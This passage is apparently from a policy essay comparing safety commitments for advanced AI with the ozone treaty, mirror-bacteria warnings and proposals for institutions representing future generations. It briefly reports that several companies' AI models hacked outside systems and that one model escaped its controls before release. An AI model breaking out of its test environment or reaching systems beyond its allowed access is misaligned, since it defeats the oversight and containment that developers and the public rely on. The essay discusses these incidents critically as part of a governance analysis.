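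The best companies got their highest grades for publishing information and their lowest for preparing to control very powerful AI, though several of their own leaders warn about the danger of losing control of it. We would expect these grades if the commitments were shadow solutions, but a company could also make an honest effort and fail, because nobody yet knows how to control a system far more capable than people. Even so, a company that can't show how it would control such a system has a good reason not to build one.

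eWeek cautions that these grades do not certify that any model is safe. OpenAI had the best score for keeping the 2023 commitments and the second-best grade in the July index. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Reviewers who relied on published policies could not have seen those warnings.

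### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

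The companies promised four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to make sure that the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them independently
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

This improves on the 2023 commitments by giving outsiders and the board a definite role. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could ask the firm that designed its controls to judge them, or exclude its greatest risks from the audit. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments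 and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real.

The auditor's task is also too narrow. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". An auditor can confirm this without judging whether the system should be built. The four layers include no level of risk at which a company must stop, so a company could pass every audit while building a system that its own researchers think has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone.

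Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

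These dates partly address one of Wang and colleagues' main criticisms of the 2023 commitments, that nobody could tell whether the companies were keeping them. Outsiders may soon be able to find out whether each company has hired an auditor. They will find it harder to judge the auditor's work, because the four layers require reports to the board but not to the public.

The signatories and the government also disagree about what comes next. Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as if the work were finished. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The Accord's text allows that it may one day make sense to turn the four layers into law.

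### Rules with penalties

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that breaks a commitment to regulators can lose money and customers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose AI, test their models and order a dangerous model off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. A fine that size might not deter a company that expected to earn more by breaking the rules, but losing the European market could cost it far more.

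Delay weakens these powers. The EU adopted the law in 2024, the duties on these developers began a year later, and the Commission could not enforce them until a year after that. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, three years after the law was adopted. That is a long delay in a field where Anthropic measures its lead over Chinese rivals in months.

The law's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold spares small companies a heavy burden, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less of it. The Commission can add models below the threshold, which helps if it notices them in time. It is less clear how far the law covers a model that a developer uses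 only internally. In September, OpenAI delayed training because a model that no customer could yet use had escaped its controls.

Illinois has made safety audits a legal duty, but they do not start until 2028. One good reason to wait is that few people know how to audit a frontier model, so a rushed requirement could produce worthless certificates. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), California's new laws set up a process for validating AI auditors, which could supply the standard that the Accord lacks. The Illinois law has a date, unlike the nuclear powers' promise to disarm, but developers may release several more generations of models before the first compulsory audit.

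The delay also gives opponents time to remove the law. The White House has proposed that federal policy should override state AI laws, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. If Congress overrode those laws without passing equivalent rules, companies could avoid compulsory audits and offer the Accord in their place, so the Accord would have displaced stronger action. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring say contains many of the Accord's principles. If it became law, the Accord would look much more like a genuine first step.

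### How voluntary steps can lead to law

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Within weeks, an executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the next White House agreement with the companies was voluntary again.

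Company safety frameworks have had more lasting effects. They began as private policies, and the Seoul commitments spread them through the industry. In 2025 California required large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them, and the EU put a similar requirement into its code of practice for the most powerful models. Legislators could copy an existing practice, and companies already following it found it harder to claim that it was impossible.

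Voluntary cooperation also teaches people how to test and audit. OpenAI and Anthropic let American government researchers test their models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of theirs, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. If the Accord's signatories hire competent auditors on time, those auditors will have at least a year's experience before Illinois requires its first audit. The ozone treaty also began with a weak first step. A few years of cooperation could build enough trust for rivals to accept inspections they would reject today.

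Whether this outweighs the danger of complacency depends on how a voluntary step affects the chance of a law. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10 per cent, a voluntary step would lower it to 9 per cent, and a good law would lower it to 5 per cent. If the chance of getting the law is 30 per cent, the average risk without the voluntary step is 8.5 per cent. If the step raises the chance of a law to 50 per cent, the average falls to 7 per cent. If it makes politicians so complacent that the chance falls to 10 per cent, the average rises to 8.6 per cent. In this example, even a fairly weak step is worth taking unless it cuts the chance of a law from 30 per cent to below 12.5 per cent.

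Companies that see their promises as a bridge to law can show it by publishing their audit results, supporting a law with similar requirements and agreeing to a date for it. These steps would be much more convincing than signing another promise. The Accord's signatories will meet regularly to set standards, and this cooperation carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A law requiring the safeguards would remove part of that risk.

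### Reasons to wait, and how people misuse them

People can also put off action for reasons that sound responsible, the most familiar being the need for more research. Waiting for more research is often wise, since a government that acts too early may ban something harmless or require the wrong thing.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new technology is dangerous, and that a rule costing 10 units would prevent all the harm. A one-year study costing 1 unit would show whether the rule is necessary. If the technology is dangerous, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will do 100 units of harm during that year. Waiting for the study then costs about 5 units on average (1 for the study, 2 in expected harm and about 2 for the chance of needing the rule afterwards), which is half the cost of imposing the rule immediately.

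But if each study only recommends another, every year of waiting loses about 3 units, and after four years the total loss is greater than the cost of the rule. If the possible harm were 10,000 units instead of 100, waiting a single year would add about 200 units of expected harm, so it would be foolish not to adopt the rule at once. Research justifies waiting only when it has a definite question and a deadline, and when the people who ordered it have agreed what they would do in response to each answer. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, but the deadline alone does not commit anyone to act on the findings.

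A company that spends a great deal on safety may start to treat the spending as proof that its next model is safe, and so as permission to proceed, much as a driver might speed because the car has good brakes. Careful work does make some systems safe enough to use, and refusing them forever would deprive people of their benefits. But a safety test can support the conclusion that a model is safe enough only if the model could have failed the test and the company would have stopped as a result.

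The hope that future AI will solve the problem resembles plans that count on later generations to remove carbon from the air. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to an effort to control superintelligence. The plan was largely to build AI systems that could do the research. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he resigned that it had struggled to get computing power.

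AI could speed up safety research while humans stay in control, because people can often check a solution that they could not have found, as when a mathematician checks a difficult proof. But people would have to trust the AI's work on making AI trustworthy. A developer who sincerely relied on this plan would fund safety research now and slow down if that research fell behind. A developer who uses the plan mainly to avoid slowing down is leaving the hardest part of the job to AI that may never be reliable enough to do it.

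### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that dramatic warnings of extinction divert attention from harms AI is causing now, such as discrimination. They also see a conflict of interest when technology leaders who profit from AI direct the public debate about its ethics. For example, a company might rather discuss a hypothetical disaster than a lawsuit over a biased hiring program.

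Conversely, the charge of distraction may itself be a way of avoiding the subject. Häggström (2024) complains in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that critics who dismiss the danger rarely explain why it isn't real. Häggström works mainly on the safety side, and his complaint is not true of every sceptic, as Thorstad's detailed criticism shows. But it applies fairly to those who tell others to stop discussing a risk without showing that the risk is small.

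In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments testing whether worry about an AI catastrophe crowds out worry about AI's present harms. The experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read news headlines about AI as a threat to human survival, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

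Two earlier studies, which Häggström calls preliminary, are consistent with this result. In a 2023 experiment by Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety were more willing to support work on present harms. Grunewald found that attention and funding for AI ethics rose during the rest of 2023, after warnings about extinction filled the news that spring. Many other things happened that year, including the rapid spread of ChatGPT, so the warnings may not have caused the increase.

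This is good evidence against the claim that worrying about extinction makes ordinary people care less about discrimination or privacy. It is weaker evidence about governments, because reading a few headlines is very different from being lobbied for years, and a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to leave something out. The voluntary commitments give the critics some support on this point. In 2023 the companies promised research on bias and privacy as well as on dangerous capabilities, but the four layers of the 2026 Accord mention only cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack other systems.

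In the safety index, however, the companies' median grade was C− for current harms and F for existential safety, so whatever politicians are talking about, the companies have done less to prepare for extinction than to deal with harms people can already see.

Each accusation can be true of some people. A chief executive who warns about extinction but fights every privacy law may be using one danger to avoid dealing with another. A minister who dismisses extinction as a distraction but does nothing about biased software may be doing the same. Jecker and colleagues avoid this mistake by calling for a "wide-angle lens" that takes both extinction and present harms seriously. Some measures would help with both. An auditor with full access to a company's records could look for discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities, and a law protecting employees who report safety problems would cover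 both kinds.

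## Ozone, mirror bacteria and a proposed convention for future generations

Governments have sometimes acted on a global danger before most of the harm occurred. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Some CFCs stay in the air for about a century, so every year of use would also harm people not yet born.

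### From Vienna to Montreal

In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to do research and share information but set no limit on CFCs. The convention looked like a shadow solution when judged by the questions that the Paris Agreement raises. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs over about twelve years.

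Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer, because the gases would have kept accumulating. But the negotiators had made the Protocol easy to strengthen. Scientists review the evidence at least every four years. If members can't reach a consensus, a large majority can tighten the limits on any chemical the Protocol already covers, and the decision binds everyone without a new treaty. Members have tightened the limits six times and amended the Protocol five times, mostly to add chemicals. By 1992 they had replaced the 50 per cent cut with a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996. The Protocol now covers nearly 100 chemicals, and every country has joined.

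The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a more recent estimate that the Antarctic hole will recover in the 2070s. Unusual winds made the 2026 hole very large, at 10.5 million square miles, but it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

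### Why countries agreed

American CFC producers resisted controls at first. Shahar and Schmidtz explain that as the producers developed new refrigeration technology and had to cope with local regulations, they came to want their foreign rivals to face the same rules. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* points out that DuPont, the leading American manufacturer, wanted the Protocol. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, so winning over one of the largest made a great difference.

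Shahar and Schmidtz use this history to argue that technology and local action matter more than global plans. But regulation also encouraged the technology. DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new American controls seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986, when controls seemed likely.

The United States also had a strong selfish reason to act. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports official estimates that the Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits. Even if no other country had cut its CFCs, the United States would have gained $1,363 billion by cutting its own. The second condition of Gardiner's prisoner's dilemma, that restraint is irrational for each country acting alone, therefore did not hold for the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs. These benefits extend far into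 the future, but if people then alive had received only a tenth of the $1,363 billion, their gain would still have been more than six times the cost.

Smaller countries could have left the work to others. The Protocol discouraged this by restricting members' trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them. Each new member therefore increased the trade that a country lost by staying out. Suppose a country saves 4 units by staying out but loses 0.1 units of trade for each member. With 24 members, it would lose 2.4 units, so it stays out. With 46, the number that had signed by the time the Protocol took effect in 1989, it would lose 4.6 units, so it joins.

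Poor countries also got ten extra years to comply and money from a special fund. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) contrasts this with climate change, whose likely victims are relatively poor and cannot pay the wealthy emitters to stop.

### Does ozone refute the storm analysis?

Ozone depletion had several features of a perfect moral storm. The gases that caused it spread everywhere, much of the harm was delayed, and no world authority could ban them. Some of the reasoning was also convenient. In 1987 the American interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats, sunglasses and suntan lotion, but these would not have protected crops.

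Gardiner could reply, as he does in *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, that a problem was never a true tyranny of the contemporary if solving it also served the living. But a fair test has to classify the problem by what people knew before the outcome. By that standard, ozone was a weak example of the intergenerational storm, since official estimates already showed a large benefit at a small cost. The ozone treaty's success is compatible with Gardiner's analysis, but it refutes the looser idea that governments will always fail when a pollutant is global and long-lived.

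The treaty's later history is harder for him to explain. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. Governments had protected living people from one danger by adding to another that would mostly affect later people. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, they agreed to phase down HFCs, which could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100. By January 2026, 172 countries had joined. Substitutes again kept the cost low, but much of the benefit will go to people who could not repay it. Governments can evidently do more for the future than pure self-interest would require when the cost is modest.

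The ozone story also involved luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, said in his Nobel lecture that industry could have chosen similar compounds containing bromine, which destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine does. In that case, he thought, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it. Gardiner (2022), in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, also says people discovered the threat to the ozone layer largely through luck, and thinks future generations deserve better protection than luck.

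### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have since identified a possible danger before anyone could create it. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the reverse forms, and some hope to use them as medicines because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of reversed molecules.

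Nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned against making one in the journal *Science*. They included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working towards a mirror cell. Their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, came with a technical report of about 300 pages. The scientists thought such a cell was at least a decade away and would require a large investment.

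They mainly feared that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system. Immune cells recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, and reversed molecules might not fit the receptors that trigger an immune response. To produce a strong antibody response, the body usually also has to cut a microbe's proteins into pieces and display them to other immune cells, but its enzymes are poor at cutting reversed proteins. The bacteria could then multiply in the blood until they killed the patient, even if they made no toxins. They might infect many animals and plants in the same way.

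Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not reproduce in mirror cells, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria could not digest them. Mirror bacteria would also have trouble digesting ordinary food, which might limit their spread. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images, and scientists could design a mirror bacterium to live on common sugars.

All this is inference from how ordinary cells work, because the most direct test would require making the dangerous organism. The probability of disaster is therefore very uncertain, but even a small probability matters when so many people could die. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of 800,000 lives. Chemists can also make mirror medicines without making a mirror cell, which is a safer way to get the benefits.

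After the warning, scientists debated the danger at 2025 conferences at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester. That year, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror life. Researchers disagreed about how far their work should go. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would make it easier to produce long mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also bring scientists closer to making a living mirror cell. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror enzymes at Westlake University in China, defended research on mirror molecules in *Nature*.

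No binding international rule followed. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, listed mirror life among the threats to humanity and complained that countries still had no plan for dealing with it. The treaty banning biological weapons would forbid making a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but it has no inspectors and doesn't stop a university from making one for research.

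The scientists who gave up this work deserve credit for looking for evidence against their own project and changing course when they found it. Rotblat did the same on the atomic bomb project, but most of his colleagues did not. The mirror bacteria scientists, however, had little temptation to continue. No company was selling mirror bacteria, few laboratories were trying to make them, and anyone who succeeded might have been among the first to die. The case shows that experts can recognise an existential danger and hold back when they have little to gain by continuing. It is weak evidence about what they would do with billions of dollars invested and a rival six months behind.

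### Officials who speak for the future

The warning about mirror bacteria also depended on volunteers, since no institution had the job of looking for dangers to future generations. Some countries have tried appointing an official to represent future generations.

| Country | Powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | A parliamentary commissioner, appointed in 2001, could demand information and ask for time to comment on bills, which could delay them. | Parliament left the post empty after 2006 and later abolished it. |
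| Hungary | An ombudsman, elected in 2008, could investigate complaints and take part in court cases. | From 2012 a new constitution replaced the post with a deputy to the general ombudsman, who had weaker powers. |
| Wales | Under a 2015 law, a commissioner reviews and advises public bodies, which must follow the advice or give good reasons for refusing. | The post still exists. |

Members of the Israeli parliament complained about the cost of the office and its interference in their work. Hungary's reform is less clearly an attack on future generations, because it also merged other specialised ombudsmen into the same office. The post of Welsh commissioner, which has weaker powers, has survived. Its first holder, Sophie Howe, opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The government cited the cost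 and the environmental damage, so it is unclear how much her opposition mattered.

Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but they illustrate a difficulty. Living people have a reason to abolish the post of an official who can delay what they want. An official who can only advise is easier to tolerate but also easier to ignore. National officials also have little power over dangers from abroad. *Protecting the Rights of Future Generations* (2015) notes that protecting the atmosphere and the oceans over the long term requires coordinated international action.

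The United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. Governments promised to take the long-term effects of their decisions into account and agreed to review their progress at the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. The declaration gives campaigners a promise to quote, much as the 1992 climate convention did, but it is not legally binding and gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous project.

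### Gardiner's proposal

Gardiner wants something much more ambitious. In *A Call for a Global Constitutional Convention Focused on Future Generations* (2014), he proposed that concerned people, organisations and governments call for a temporary world assembly to design institutions that would protect later generations. His model is the 1787 Philadelphia convention that wrote the US Constitution. The assembly would recommend new institutions, changes to existing ones, or both, and start setting them up, but it would not govern anyone itself.

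His argument begins with the tyranny of the contemporary, which he regards as a permanent threat, like dictatorship or the oppression of minorities. Societies have constitutions and courts to guard against those dangers, but nothing comparable for this one. Existing institutions claim responsibility for the long term, yet their record on the climate shows that they neglect it. The duty to repair or replace them therefore returns to the citizens, as in his example of the city without police.

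He suggests guidelines for the convention without deciding what it should produce. He says it should consider a broad range of threats instead of one at a time, and mainly propose permanent institutions. People expected to live in different periods, over centuries and probably millennia, should have separate representatives. If a plan to cool the planet helped people in 2100 but endangered people in 2300, for example, one spokesperson for "the future" could not easily argue for both. The new institutions and existing ones should also be answerable to each other.

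The results of Gardiner's convention could include national commissioners and extra parliamentary chambers, but he argues that these would not be enough by themselves. To deal with a global threat, every country would need such a chamber, and the chambers would have to send delegates somewhere to coordinate. He says people would then already be building something like his convention. He accepts that a UN envoy for future generations might be useful for a while, but calls the idea "woefully inadequate" to the scale of the problem.

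### Whom would the delegates serve?

Living people would choose the delegates, pay them and decide whether to accept their proposals. The interests that weaken climate treaties could therefore weaken the convention too. The philosopher Anja Karnein worries that an institution with an open-ended mandate could lose focus, or give too much weight to present people's ideas about what future people want. An oil company and an environmental group, for example, could both claim to represent people living in 2200.

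Gardiner answers that every political institution risks bias, and that people normally respond with checks and balances and rules on openness. Anyone who treats bias as a decisive objection only when an institution would protect future people may be applying a convenient double standard. This is a good reply to those who would reject the idea outright, but ordinary checks work largely because the people an institution harms can complain, sue or vote, which future people cannot do.

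Philadelphia is a troubling model in this respect, because the delegates reached agreement partly at the expense of enslaved people, who had no delegates there. The convention protected the import of slaves for twenty years. It also counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in Congress, which gave slave states more power. A convention for future generations would have to reach all its agreements on behalf of people who cannot be there.

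Some safeguards might help. Organisers could choose some delegates by lot from the general public, bar delegates from working for affected industries for some years after the convention, and require each proposal to state its expected effects on people in 2100, 2200 and 2300, so that outsiders could check the estimates. Future people would still have no say, but it would be harder to neglect them without anyone noticing.

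### By what authority?

Critics also say that such a convention would be undemocratic, because it might restrict what voters can do through their own governments. Gardiner replies that if people care about later generations but elections and markets don't reflect that concern, the present system already frustrates what they want. He also denies that people must have a single, all-powerful representative. Americans elect city, state and federal governments with overlapping powers, and none of these makes the others undemocratic.

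His argument depends on how much people actually care about future generations. If most voters would accept higher taxes to prevent a disaster in 2200, an institution that made governments act on that willingness would serve democracy. If voters understood the danger and still refused, the institution would be overruling them. That might be right, as it is when a court protects a minority from a majority, but the justification would be different. A vote in each country on the convention's proposals would show which is the case.

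Karnein adds that living people can make themselves heard only in the present, so they should have as much chance as possible to do so. Gardiner replies that living people can already overturn any arrangement that treats them unfairly, while future people can't. Israel's parliament shows how easily the living can do this.

He also denies that he is proposing a world government. The convention could recommend a network of limited bodies and would have to consider how to restrain them. But it would still need a way to enforce its rules. Shahar and Schmidtz point out that the UN Charter already forbids countries to attack one another, yet when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, other governments still had to choose how to respond. They doubt that a global constitution could do better at forcing China, India or the United States to control emissions. The Montreal Protocol is a partial answer because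 its trade restrictions made joining attractive without any threat of war. But the restrictions worked because substitutes were cheap, and a country that thought its survival depended on a dangerous weapon might accept the loss of trade.

### Does the mandate need to be so broad?

Karnein thinks it is fairly clear which policies would do lasting and devastating harm, so she finds institutions with specific goals more promising. She would reserve special protection for cases where later people would permanently have to spend most of their creative energy avoiding disasters that earlier generations caused.

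Gardiner objects that this would permit a "squandering generation", which inherits a thriving country with good roads and clean rivers. Its members could easily maintain these, but they can't be bothered. They use everything up for their own pleasure and stop just short of Karnein's threshold, leaving their successors much poorer but still able to scrape by. Most people would agree that the squanderers have behaved badly.

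The example shows that people owe the future more than protection from the worst disasters, but it doesn't show that one institution has to enforce all of these obligations. A small body that dealt only with threats to human survival would be easier to set up. It would also have less reason to interfere in ordinary politics, and such interference was one of the complaints in Israel. But ozone and mirror bacteria support Gardiner's point that new dangers are not always obvious. A fixed list of threats written for such a body in 2020 would probably have left out mirror bacteria. The best compromise might be to give the body broad powers to investigate but narrow powers to act.

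### Is it too slow?

Gardiner answers Bourban's worry about time by pointing out that the Philadelphia convention needed only a few months. He adds that a new convention would be worth having even if it came too late to help with the climate. People defend solar geoengineering as a backup plan in case climate talks fail. Gardiner thinks that if such a plan is worth pursuing, a convention is at least as worthwhile and may be easier to achieve. To the objection that a convention is politically impossible, he replies that people said the same about the fall of the Berlin Wall and the peaceful end of apartheid.

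These examples show that rapid change is possible, but they don't make it likely in any particular case. Gardiner's replies also concern climate change, and advanced AI is developing much faster. Even with the Philadelphia convention, almost two years passed between the first meeting and the start of the new government. A world convention would probably take longer, while AI companies release several generations of models in two years.

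Once a permanent institution exists, however, it can act quickly, just as members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty. Because the institution has to be created first, the convention is more useful against dangers that are still some way off. If the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria were right that nobody could make them for at least a decade, there may be time to create an institution to prevent that. People who think advanced AI could become uncontrollable within a few years would have to rely on existing governments and laws.
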